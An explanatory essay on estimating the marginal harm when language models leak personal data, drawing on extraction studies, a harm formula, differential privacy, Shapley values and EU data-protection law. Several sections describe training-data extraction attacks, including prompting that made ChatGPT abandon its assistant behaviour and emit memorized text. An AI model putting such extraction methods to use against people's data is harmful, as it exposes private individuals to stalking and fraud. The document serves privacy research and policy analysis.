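# Estimating the marginal harm of personal data leaked by language models

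## How personal data gets into a language model and out again

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word comes next. Developers train it by running a huge amount of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions improve. Some of that text contains personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, such as a phone number, a home address or a diagnosis. Models sometimes reproduce this data. The harm this does is hard to estimate because companies and criminals already sell much of the same information.

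Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, to print one man's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, all of them accurate. The prompt, according to Carlini (2020) in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, was "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg...". *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) calls the man Peter W. and reports that a web search found his details on only six pages, all professional ones. He had put them online himself as contact information for a software project. Before publishing, the researchers got his permission to use the example with the details masked.

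The leak appears to have done Peter little marginal harm. Marginal harm is the expected harm with the leak minus the expected harm in the baseline, a world where the leak never happened but search engines and data sellers carry on as usual. In Peter's baseline, six web pages already listed his details, so anyone who wanted to ring him could search for his name. A stalker would be unlikely to start by prompting GPT-2 with "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg".

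Wallace and colleagues accept that none of this was secret but still see a problem with the leak. Their argument rests on contextual integrity, the idea that people share information for a particular setting and that moving it elsewhere can violate their privacy even if it was never hidden. Peter gave out his number so that people could reach him about software, but a customer service chatbot built on GPT-2 might give it to someone complaining about a parcel. Search engines also copy personal data, but they show it in search results, where people expect to find it. The objection seems fair, but it concerns where the number might appear next, and nobody has shown that Peter received any unwanted calls.

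The experiment was also designed to limit harm. Carlini explains that the team chose GPT-2 because its developers had used only public text, so the experiment would expose nothing new. Peter's case therefore doesn't show that leaks are harmless in general, because the potential harm to a person depends a good deal on where the model's developer got the data.

### Into the training text

Most of the personal data in language models comes from the open web. To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The twelfth most common domain in the collection was Pastebin, a site for posting raw text, which Carlini and colleagues identify as a known host of sensitive material. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports that developers now gather terabytes from nearly the whole internet, often with little or no filtering of private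 information. Filtering is difficult even for developers who want to do it, because a good filter would have to delete a private person's phone number but keep a US president's life story.

Some of the personal data in training text is more sensitive than a work number. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, note that researchers have found Social Security numbers and breached datasets there, and list data brokers among developers' sources. Models can therefore be trained on personal data that comes directly from companies that trade in it.

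Conversations with chatbots are the second source. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*) read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default, which can include uploaded files and whatever people disclose about their health. Anthropic used to ask for permission, but in September 2025 it switched to using chats unless the customer opts out, and it extended storage for those who don't from 30 days to five years (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025, *Position*). King and Saade count at least two major chatbots that offer no opt-out, and they found little information on whether developers remove identifying details before training.

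A person may tell a chatbot about a miscarriage or a debt that they have never mentioned on a website, or perhaps to anyone else. If a model later reproduced that information, the baseline would differ from the one for scraped pages, because the information would not already be public.

Private records can also enter through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized collection. A hospital might use its clinical notes, or a company its email. Google trained an early autocomplete feature for Gmail on users' private messages, reportedly with privacy protections, and Carlini and colleagues use it as their example of a model whose leaks would expose messages that were actually private. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* that models tend to retain what they processed late in training, because later adjustments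 overwrite traces of earlier text. Fine-tuning comes last, so models may be more likely to retain the most private records.

### Memorization, extraction and retrieval

A language model cannot necessarily repeat a phone number that appears in its training text. At each position in the text, training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, so the penalty is smaller when that probability is higher. Developers adjust the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. In principle, a model that had stored every document word for word would have the lowest total, but in practice models mostly learn general patterns, which are enough to predict grammar and common facts well. These patterns don't help predict the digits of a particular person's phone number, so a model can predict the number reliably only by storing it.

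A model memorizes training text when it stores the text in its parameters and can reproduce it. Memorization is much more likely when the text is repeated, even within a single page. Not all memorization is a privacy problem. Given the start of an address on Main Street in San Francisco, GPT-2 supplies a correct zip code for the city, which it could have learned from many pages. To separate such cases from Peter's, Carlini and colleagues call a string *k*-eidetic memorized if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training documents. Memorization looks more like a leak when *k* is smaller.

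Extraction means getting memorized training data out of a model by prompting it. The same paper formally defines a string as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. Taken literally, this definition includes trivial cases, since a model will usually repeat a phone number if the prompt contains the number and asks for it back. The researchers therefore kept their prompts short, and the prompt that produced Peter's number did not contain it.

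They also weren't looking for Peter. They generated a large amount of text from GPT-2 and picked out passages that it rated as far more probable than another measure did, such as a smaller model's rating. This comparison helps identify memorized text because a memorized sentence gets a high rating mainly from the model that stored it, while an ordinary sentence gets one from both models. The team then searched the web for the passages and asked OpenAI to check them against the training text. Someone with a grudge has a different task, because he wants one particular person's details.

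Xiong and colleagues separate two kinds of memorization test by how much help the attacker gets. In one, the tester already has the training document, gives the model the first part and checks whether it produces the rest. This is the better measure of what a model has stored. In the other, the tester has no access to the training text and must find a prompt that makes the model reproduce it, which is closer to what a criminal could do.

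A model can leak personal data even when nobody is trying to extract it. In *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) reserve "extraction" for deliberate attempts and use "regurgitation" for any output that copies training text, whatever the user intended. They argue that memorization happens during training and that the output only reveals it. A filter added after training may effectively block phone numbers from the output, but the numbers remain in the parameters. If the parameters are public, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter.

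Personal data can also reach the user by a separate route, retrieval, in which the model fetches information from the web or a database while answering. The model need not have memorized the data, but the result looks much the same to the user. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked ChatGPT for his own number and got a real one that he had used for many years before moving to Australia. It seems to have come from a PDF of a public-records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. ChatGPT also gave his old address, which was in the same document. Mireshghallah and Li distinguish the model as a data store from the model as a search engine. The second role is growing because AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) now routinely query databases, search document collections and keep records of past sessions (*Agents That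 Know Too Much*, 2026).

The two routes call for different remedies. If a website takes down a page, search tools will usually stop finding it before long. A memorized copy stays in the model until the developer retrains or alters it, and Carlini and colleagues found text in GPT-2 that its original site had already removed. With retrieval, however, a model can find a page published that morning and use details from one source to find another.

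### Where else the data is for sale

Data brokers are companies that collect and sell data about people they have no direct relationship with. They buy or gather information such as public records, purchase histories and app data, combine it into profiles or lists, and sell these to advertisers, lenders, other brokers and sometimes governments.

People-search sites are the data brokers that ordinary people are most likely to encounter. A visitor types in a name and gets a profile, often with past and present home addresses, phone numbers and relatives. Some of the information is free, and the rest usually costs a small fee. For someone who wants to find an American adult, these sites are the obvious alternative to a language model.

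Stolen-data markets are the forums, shops and messaging channels where people trade illegally obtained personal data. Sellers get the data from hacked companies, infected computers and phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or card numbers. One standard product is the "fullz", criminal slang for a package of identity data that typically includes a name, address, birth date and Social Security number. Unlike customers of a people-search site, buyers in these markets risk being cheated by the seller or watched by the police.

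### From a leak to an injury

Six steps separate a number in a model's parameters from a person being worse off, and a different kind of evidence applies to each.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model holds the datum | Searches of training text; memorization tests by people who have that text |
| Someone gets it out | Extraction studies in which the tester has only an ordinary user's access |
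| That person can tell it is correct | Counts of how often such outputs are real and how often the model made them up |
| That person lacked it before | What search engines, data brokers and stolen-data markets offer, at what price and effort |
| That person misuses it | Court cases, fraud reports, studies of what criminals do with stolen records |
| The victim suffers a loss | Surveys of victims about money, time, fear and physical danger |

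An injury by this route requires all six steps, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely step. In Peter's case, the first three held, the fourth mostly failed, and the researchers did not want to attempt the fifth.

The third step, checking whether the output is real, is easy to overlook. A model can produce a string of digits in the right format whether or not it has memorized a real number. A news story archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, describes a run of GPT-2 output with the area code 617 in which most of the numbers were not active. It was hard to tell whether the model had memorized the valid ones or produced them by chance. Public data can be checked by looking it up, as the GPT-2 researchers did, but a person who can look up a number had little need of the model. A leak adds the most when the information appears nowhere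 else, which also makes it the hardest to confirm. A phone number takes one call to test, but a diagnosis may be impossible to verify, though a blackmailer or a gossip might not care whether it is true.

The evidence for the last two steps has to come largely from research on data breaches. Researchers can survey breach victims because there are many of them and they are often notified by letter, whereas a person whose address came out of a chatbot will rarely find out. Using breach evidence is reasonable, but a thief with a million complete records operates differently from someone who has extracted one phone number from a model.

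Some injuries don't pass through all six steps. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, reports on Fernando, a Spanish engineer whose number Gemini, and at least once ChatGPT, gave to strangers as the contact for businesses he had nothing to do with. Between August and October he received at least eight calls or messages, including a refund demand meant for an online pharmacy and a query about an order of mangoes. Nobody attacked him or misused his number. The callers thought they were contacting the businesses. Fernando mostly lost time and patience. One woman may well have lost more privacy than he did, because she sent him her name, her photograph and a question about an intimate medical treatment, believing she was writing to a clinic.

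## What counts as marginal harm

Without the chatbots' mistake, the strangers who called Fernando would have found the pharmacy's real number or given up, so nearly all of the nuisance was marginal harm. Most leaks are harder to judge because the person who wants the data usually has other ways to get it.

Suppose a model gives a man the new address of a woman who has left him, and he attacks her there. The leak probably changed little if he would otherwise have bought the address from a people-search site that evening, but it may account for the whole attack if she had kept the address off all such sites.

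Marginal harm is only the harm that the leak added. Total harm is all the harm the victim suffers from the attack, however the attacker found the address, and it can be enormous even when the marginal harm is close to zero.

Average harm also differs from marginal harm. If criminals misuse a million Social Security numbers and cause $50 million in losses, the average loss is $50 per number. But exposing one of those numbers for the sixth time doesn't cost its owner another $50, because the first exposure probably did most of the damage.

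Marginal harm also differs from the attacker's gain. If the man would have paid $20 for the address and the model gives it to him free, he is $20 better off, but she is no worse off than in the baseline. The harm can also exceed the gain, as when a thief sells someone's identity for a few dollars and leaves the victim with months of phone calls to banks.

### The formula

Let N be the number of people seeking a piece of personal data, p the share of them who obtain it, m the chance that someone who has obtained it misuses it, and L the victim's average loss from one misuse. Expected harm is these four numbers multiplied together. Writing 0 for the baseline and 1 for the world with the leak, and assuming that m and L are the same in both, marginal harm is

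ΔH = (N₁·p₁ − N₀·p₀)·m·L

The part in brackets is the number of extra people who end up with the data. It equals N₀·(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)·p₁. The first term is the increase in successes among people who were already looking, and the second is the number of successes among people who only now start looking. Because of this second group, even data that was already public can do more harm once it becomes easier to reach.

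If the leak attracts no newcomers, N stays the same and only p matters. Let e be the chance that the model gives a seeker the correct data, and assume that this is independent of whether the other sources do. A seeker then fails only if every baseline source fails him, which has probability 1 − p₀, and the model fails him too, which has probability 1 − e. So 1 − p₁ = (1 − p₀)(1 − e), and rearranging gives

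p₁ − p₀ = e(1 − p₀)

If a model gives the right address to 20% of the people who ask, and 90% of those who receive it would have found it anyway, the leak raises the share of people who find the address by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points. If only 10% would have found it anyway, the increase is 18 points. The marginal harm is then nine times as large, although the model gives the right address just as often. An extraction study can at best estimate how often the model gives the right address, which sets an upper limit on the increase.

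The independence assumption is doubtful for text from the open web. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organization, argues in *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026) that the people most at risk from memorization are those with large digital footprints, such as academics and journalists, because models mostly memorize text that appears on many pages. These people are also easy to find with a search engine. Someone who has tried every other source without success is probably looking for an obscure person, and will probably fail with the model too. The value of e should be the success rate among such seekers, so using the overall rate will tend to overstate the harm. For private emails that a company used in fine-tuning, p₀ may be close to zero, in which case the two rates are nearly equal.

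Treating m and L as fixed is also a simplification. Newcomers may just be curious, which would lower m, and a second thief may find that the victim has already frozen her credit, which would lower L. Fernando's case doesn't fit the formula very well, since nobody was looking for him.

### A checklist for claims about added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for judging how much a model adds to an existing risk of deliberate misuse. They wanted to know whether publishing a model's parameters increases the danger of scams, cyberattacks or faked intimate images beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already create. The steps also apply fairly well to leaked personal data, though that was not the paper's subject.

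An estimate of marginal harm begins with threat identification, which means naming the misuse, who might attempt it and with what resources. "A man with no technical skill and $20 looks for the address of a woman who moved last year" is specific enough to work with, while "loss of privacy" is too vague. A fraudster who wants a hundred thousand complete identities is a separate threat, and the marginal harm may be quite different even if the model is the same.

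The analyst next estimates the existing risk, p₀, which is how often the man would succeed with search engines, people-search sites and mutual friends. The analyst then lists existing defenses, whose effect on the harm of a leak depends on where they act. A bank's fraud checks work against a thief wherever he got the data, so they reduce the harm of a leak. But removing an address from people-search sites lowers p₀, which makes a leak of the same address more harmful, because the model is then one of the few places left to find it.

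The fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, requires a comparison. A researcher could give the same list of names to two groups, one with the usual tools and the other with the model as well, and count how many correct addresses each group finds. Showing that the model can print real addresses isn't enough to establish marginal risk. The risk also can't be dismissed just because an alternative exists. People had long used Photoshop to fake sexual images, yet Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models added considerable risk because they let people without any expertise make such images of specific individuals.

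The analyst then considers how easily new defenses could deal with the added risk. A company that runs its own chatbot can filter addresses out of the answers, but if it has published the model's parameters, it can't recall the copies others have downloaded. Victims can change a phone number, with some trouble, but not a birth date or a diagnosis.

Last, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. For leaked data, the most important one to write down is usually the guess about p₀.

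Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but doesn't by itself show an increase in risk. The GPT-2 extraction study would also be incomplete by this standard, though it had a different purpose.

The framework also allows baselines other than the world as it is. A developer deciding whether to add a filter against leaks should compare the model with the same model plus the filter. Someone asking what chatbots have done to privacy should compare the world with one that has no chatbots, and will get a different number. The framework's designers acknowledge that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

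### With and without one person's data

Privacy researchers have two precise ways to compare a world that includes someone's data with one that doesn't. However, both methods compare training runs and don't measure the resulting harm.

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. Take two collections of training text, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person's data. The procedure involves random noise, so either collection could lead to many different models. It is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

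Pr[the model trained on D is in S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[the model trained on D′ is in S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. (Developers often use a slightly looser version.) When ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so including the person's data can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, and that covers the model reciting her phone number. When ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the guarantee rules out very little. Lower values of ε require more noise, and ICLE notes that this kind of training generally costs a model some performance.

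If the rest of the world stays the same, differential privacy limits a person's expected harm with her data in the training text to exp(ε) times her expected harm without it. This is only an upper limit, and it is the same for her birth date as for her HIV status. It also depends on what counts as her data. If the developer protects one document at a time and the same information appears in five others, the model can still learn it from those.

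Counterfactual memorization is a score for a single piece of training text, x. Researchers train many models on random portions of the collection, so that some models see x and others don't, and then calculate

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models that saw it) − (average accuracy on x of models that did not)

If models trained on a sentence predict 90% of its words and models not trained on it predict 30%, the score is the difference, 0.6. Subtracting removes whatever a model could have predicted from other text, so the San Francisco zip code that GPT-2 produced would score low.

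An odd sentence from a forgotten recipe may score very high even though repeating it harms nobody. A phone number that appears on six pages may score close to zero, because a model trained without one of those pages was probably trained on some of the others, yet a stranger may still be able to extract it. Both measures also leave out everything beyond the training text, so they give the same result whether a data broker sells the number for a dollar or nobody else has it.

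### When either source would be enough

Estimating the marginal harm of each source separately can miss harm that any one of them could cause alone. Suppose that a model and a people-search site would each give a stalker the address he wants, and that the resulting harm is 100. If either disappears, he can use the other, so each has a marginal harm of zero, although removing both would prevent a harm of 100. Each company can truthfully tell a regulator that stopping alone would not reduce the harm.

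The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids this. It gives each source the average harm it adds when the sources are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Here, whichever of the model and the site comes first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 50, and the shares add up to the total. With ten such sources, each would get 10.

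This doesn't predict what happens when a source goes away, though it seems a reasonable way to divide blame. *Network Harms* (Wang, 2024), a comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, describes the opposite kind of case, which shows why. An attacker has a record of an unnamed person who is a Pisces and whose favorite color is blue, and he knows that it belongs to either John or Jane. He then gets another dataset, which lists John as an Aquarius, so the record must be Jane's. Neither dataset was enough alone to identify her. If identifying her leads to a harm of 100, the two cases compare as follows.

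| Sources available | Harm if either source is enough | Harm if the attacker needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Each of the two sources has a Shapley share of 50%, whether the attacker needs both or either is enough. But removing one source prevents all of the harm in the first case and none of it in the second. Someone deciding which source to fix should look at how much harm removing it would prevent.

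Wang mainly criticizes courts for tending to judge each data broker's sale in isolation, when the harm from a sale depends on what other brokers sell. In one example, nine brokers anonymize their data carefully and a tenth does it badly. Buyers can combine each careful broker's data only with the careless broker's, so the careless one is involved in all nine combinations and should bear more of the liability. If each combination causes 10 units of harm, the Shapley shares are 45 for the careless broker and 5 for each of the others. Removing the careless broker would prevent all 90 units, while removing a careful one would prevent only 10.

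Wang is especially concerned about identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, because they help buyers match people across datasets. A leaked phone number could therefore do more harm than a few unwanted calls if it lets someone connect a name to a record they already hold.

At least one court has counted the availability of information from other sources in a defendant's favor. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Kochava, a data broker whose location data could reveal visits to places such as reproductive health clinics. A federal court dismissed the first complaint in May 2023. Wang reports that the court considered the invasion of privacy less severe partly because the information could be "accessible through other, lawful means", such as watching someone in public. The FTC then amended its complaint to allege that Kochava itself drew inferences about people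 and that others had actually used location data to target people. The court let the case go ahead in February 2024.

The court's first argument had the right form, but it seems to have set p₀ much too high. An alternative belongs in the baseline only to the extent that people would use it. Anyone may lawfully follow a stranger down the street, but very few people would follow her for three months. A buyer can get three months of her movements in a single purchase.

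The baseline can also change. Wang expects one-stop shops for sensitive data to disappear as states pass data broker laws and the FTC pursues the worst offenders. If they do, p₀ will fall, and a published model that stores an address could go from one of many sources to the only one. An analyst should therefore report both the harm that one developer could prevent alone and the harm that a regulator could prevent by removing every source within its reach.

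### The objection from rights

Some critics would say that both figures measure the wrong thing, because a company that mishandles someone's data wrongs that person even if everyone already had the data and nothing bad comes of it. Adding this wrong to L doesn't meet the objection. The formula would multiply it by 1 − p₀, reducing it because of other companies' disclosures, and the critics don't think those disclosures make it any less serious.

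European law is close to this view, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the handling of personal data whether or not anyone is harmed by it. If a trained model contains personal data, the people concerned may have rights to see, correct or delete it, and whoever runs the model needs a legal basis for doing so. Whether these rights and duties apply to a model therefore depends largely on whether its parameters can count as personal data.

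In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded that language models don't store personal data, because a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". According to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), an adviser to the commissioner, speaking for himself, argued that the GDPR has no category for data that is only probably personal, and that a regulator can't fine a company over a possibility. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems rejected the Hamburg position and replied that an order to delete data needs less proof than a fine.

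The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which oversees consistent application of the GDPR, took a middle position that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepted that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and left regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract the person's data from the model, and that a user could get it through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider the means that people are reasonably likely to use, including the time and money required. They may reach different conclusions about a model open to the public and one available only to a company's employees.

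The board asks whether e in the formula is negligible, not what p₀ is. Information available elsewhere can even count against the developer, because it may help someone identify the person an output is about.

Since then, who holds the data has come to matter more in European law. Malta's data protection regulator notes in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that the European Data Protection Board's newest guidelines take account of a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board published as a draft in July, explains that the same records can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. For example, a hospital may be able to identify its patients from a set of records when an independent research institute can't. The board warns regulators not to rely on a supposed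 lack of motive, but lets them consider whether the data is valuable enough to justify the effort of identifying someone. An analyst estimating N and p would consider much the same things.

The board published a second draft that day, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), and took comments until October 30. It contains a fairly pure version of the rights objection, that putting data on a public web page is not consent to scraping and that people have an interest in "retaining control over their own personal data" whether or not harm follows. But developers usually justify scraping by claiming a legitimate interest, which they must weigh against the interests of the people affected. Harm matters in that weighing, because the board wants it to include how sensitive the data is and how likely bad consequences are. The board adds that people who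 made their data visible to everyone can more reasonably expect others to use it. A developer that trains a text model only on material people clearly made public, limits memorization and meets some further conditions would generally pass.

ICLE, by contrast, argues in its brief that parameters record probabilities of word sequences, not entries like the rows of a database, and that memorization of personal data is unusual. It concludes that the law should focus on what a model discloses and what harm results. ICLE finds that US federal law mostly works this way already. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and doesn't reach a developer just because some health information was in its training text. ICLE argues that treating parameters as stored personal data would burden a useful technology to prevent very little harm, especially if regulators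 also mistook false model output for leaks.

On the point about databases, the EDPB's opinion says that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that only software can read. That seems right, since a compressed file of addresses is still a file of addresses. The rarity of leaks is also a weaker defense than it looks, because the board's test covers every individual in the training data, and a low average doesn't help the person whose number the model outputs. A survey of American statutes can't establish what European law requires.

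ICLE has a stronger case on remedies. Its brief describes the techniques for removing specific information from a trained model as immature, and the EDPB concedes that developers can't easily delete personal data from one. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this admission but complains that the board doesn't always adjust its demands to match. For especially sensitive data such as health information, the board proposes filtering outputs for now and considering deletion techniques as they improve. Filtering reduces e only if whoever runs the model keeps the filter on.

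ICLE's position isn't a marginal harm test either, because under a law triggered by disclosure, a hospital that reveals a diagnosis without permission can be liable even if the patient's neighbors already knew.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposed package to simplify EU digital rules, would change the definition of personal data. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* present the change as bringing the definition into line with the EU court's rulings. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor told lawmakers that the change would not do this and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

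A right that covers all personal data gives little help in deciding which leaks to test for first. A model may break the law by reciting either a plumber's business number or a psychiatric record, but few people would want a developer to spend equal effort on each. Marginal harm is useful for ranking these leaks, but a low estimate is not by itself a defense for a developer that has broken the law.

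## How much personal data can be extracted from models

Published extraction rates vary widely, partly because researchers run different tests, and only some of these resemble what an attacker could do.

In passage completion, the tester gives the model a passage from the training text, cut off just before a phone number or email address, and checks whether the model supplies the rest. In name recall, the tester gives the model a person's name, perhaps with one other detail, and asks for that person's phone number. In untargeted generation, the tester has the model generate a lot of text without asking about anyone in particular, then checks whose data appears in it.

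An attacker who wants one person needs name recall to work. A spammer who will take anyone can use untargeted generation. Passage completion fits neither of them well, because someone who has the page up to the phone number can usually read the phone number too. (Redacted documents are an exception. Someone holding an anonymized medical record might try to get the patient's name from a model trained on the original.)

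### The early attacks

Carlini, Tramèr and their co-workers attacked GPT-2 in 2020 using untargeted generation. They produced 600,000 passages, selected 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 were. Most of the 604 were things like news, error logs and license terms. Outside the news items, 46 passages named individuals. Another 32 passages contained contact details. Half of these concerned businesses, leaving 16 with the contact details of private individuals.

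The team checked only a small part of what GPT-2 generated, so sixteen is not an estimate of how many people's details the model had stored. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. The team found 273 of the memorized passages by prompting with snippets of web text. GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of these when given the same snippet again, but it reproduced nearly all of them when given the full text leading up to the passage.

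*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) investigated why two kinds of test gave very different results. In passage completion, many models could reproduce about 1% of their training text, but the GPT-2 attack had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001%. Either the attackers' prompts were poor, or the attacks worked and nobody could check the output. The team repeated the GPT-2 attack on nine open models with public training text, using an index to check every output automatically. From a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per model, they recovered between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct memorized strings, so the earlier figure had been low mainly because outputs were hard to check.

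The same team then tested ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time and seemed to reproduce almost no training text. They found an attack that made it stop behaving like an assistant, after which it produced training text about 150 times as often. Its training as an assistant had hidden the memorized text without removing it. For $200, they recovered more than ten thousand training examples, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of public web text. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. The attack didn't work on the other production models they tried.

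The cost of about two cents per extracted example is not the cost per phone number, because the examples could be any kind of text. For the open models, the team also counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, and a phone number alone is shorter than that.

Newer production models also store a lot of their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, 2026) recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without needing to bypass any safeguards. But copies and quotations of that novel are all over the web, so this is weak evidence that someone could extract a phone number that appears on one page.

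### Remembering and guessing

Suppose a web page says that Anna Keller works at a firm called Baumann, and the model completes her email address as anna.keller@ followed by the firm's domain. The model may have memorized the address, or it may have guessed it from her name and employer, as any salesperson would. A passage completion test counts the address as a leak in either case.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection of web text that the researchers could search. They found nearly 50,000 pages, in 32 languages, that contained a name, an email address and a phone number, and gave each model the 100 tokens that came before the address or number. The largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%)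 and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The smallest correctly completed 0.23% of the email addresses and 0.03% of the phone numbers.

The researchers then measured how much of each answer the prompt had given away. Their basic score is

c = (length of the longest string that the prompt and the answer share) / (length of the answer)

so a prompt that contains the whole answer scores 1. (For email addresses they score the parts before and after the @ separately and take a weighted average.) On the largest model, correctly completed email addresses had an average score of 0.90, against 0.50 for the failures. For phone numbers the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues kept only the cases with a score below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. Many of the phone numbers had come from prompts that already included a fax number or extension differing by a digit or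 two. There were a few exceptions, such as an English phone number that the largest model completed although the longest match in the prompt covered only a fifth of it.

I think the most convincing part is a further check in which the team ran the same kind of test on 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training text. The models could not have memorized these addresses, yet they completed them about as often as addresses that were in the training text, provided the hints were equally strong.

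Name recall succeeded even less often. The models gave the right email address at most 0.06% of the time when prompted in the page's own language, and English prompts raised this to only about 0.11%. Roughly 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, and most followed an obvious pattern based on the name. The models gave the right phone number less than 0.01% of the time, and in every success the digits were part of an email address in the prompt.

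Researchers used untargeted generation to produce 20,000 passages for each language and type of data. The largest model's output included 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, with a success rate of about 0.3% for each. Many of the outputs were generic, such as email addresses beginning with "info@".

Removing the hints brings the test closer to measuring marginal harm. A correct guess exposes a real address just as memory does, but an attacker who supplied nine of the ten digits hardly needed a model for the last one. The control shows that completing the easy addresses is no evidence that the models memorized them, though they may have.

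The larger limitation is that the models are small and old by current standards. The study also leaves out fine-tuning and attackers with access to the parameters. The near-zero rates therefore shouldn't be applied to a modern chatbot.

Some evidence also suggests that models completing a passage do more than guess from names. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) translated English web passages leading up to email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles into Italian, Spanish, French and German. Models including GPT-J, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 still completed some of the details correctly after a faithful translation, but far fewer after a loose paraphrase, even one in English. A guess based on someone's name should work as well after a paraphrase that keeps the name, so the wording was probably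 triggering something the models had stored. A developer who tests its privacy filters only in English could therefore miss leaks in other languages, but an attacker needs something close to the original passage.

### Real addresses from almost nothing

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models whose training text included about half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. It counted an output as a leak only if it matched one of the 86,689 email addresses or 27,262 phone numbers that appeared in that text. Hints in the prompt can't explain the results, because the most basic prompts contained no names and no real text.

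GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, produced an average of 374 real Enron-related email addresses from 5,000 near-empty prompts. Giving it the opening words of real training emails raised this average only to 413, but raised the count of phone numbers from 76 to 180.

Larger models produced far more real addresses. Four Pythia models, trained on the same text in the same order, produced 1, 6, 88 and 263 as their size rose from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

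Some of these may be guesses too. Many Enron employees had addresses that combined their first and last names, so a model that had learned the format could produce a real address by filling in a common name. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, using passage completion, and it produced 333 correct addresses, or 0.95%. As with their other models, the prompts that produced correct addresses contained more hints than the prompts that failed, though the difference was smaller (0.77 against 0.55).

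The number of times an address had appeared in the training text made a very large difference to whether GPT-J and the other models produced it, which we wouldn't expect if they were only guessing. The table pools all the models and prompts that Makhlouf and colleagues used.

| Times the email address appeared in training text | Addresses | Recovered at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
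| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The extraction rate for phone numbers shows the same pattern, rising from 1.4% for numbers that appeared once to 26.3% for those that appeared at least 46 times. Knowing someone's name doesn't help much in guessing their phone number, although numbers within one company often share all but the last few digits.

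### Why repetition matters

Each time a phone number appears in the training data, training adjusts the model's parameters to make those digits slightly more probable. One adjustment is usually too small to make the number the model's most likely output, and training on later text moves the parameters in other directions. If the number appears repeatedly, the adjustments add up. Phone numbers in email signatures are a good example, because every reply quotes the signature again.

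In the GPT-2 study, researchers found a single page that listed many web links, some of them repeatedly. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link they checked that appeared at least 33 times, and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. Without extra help, the smallest version couldn't reproduce even a link that appeared 359 times.

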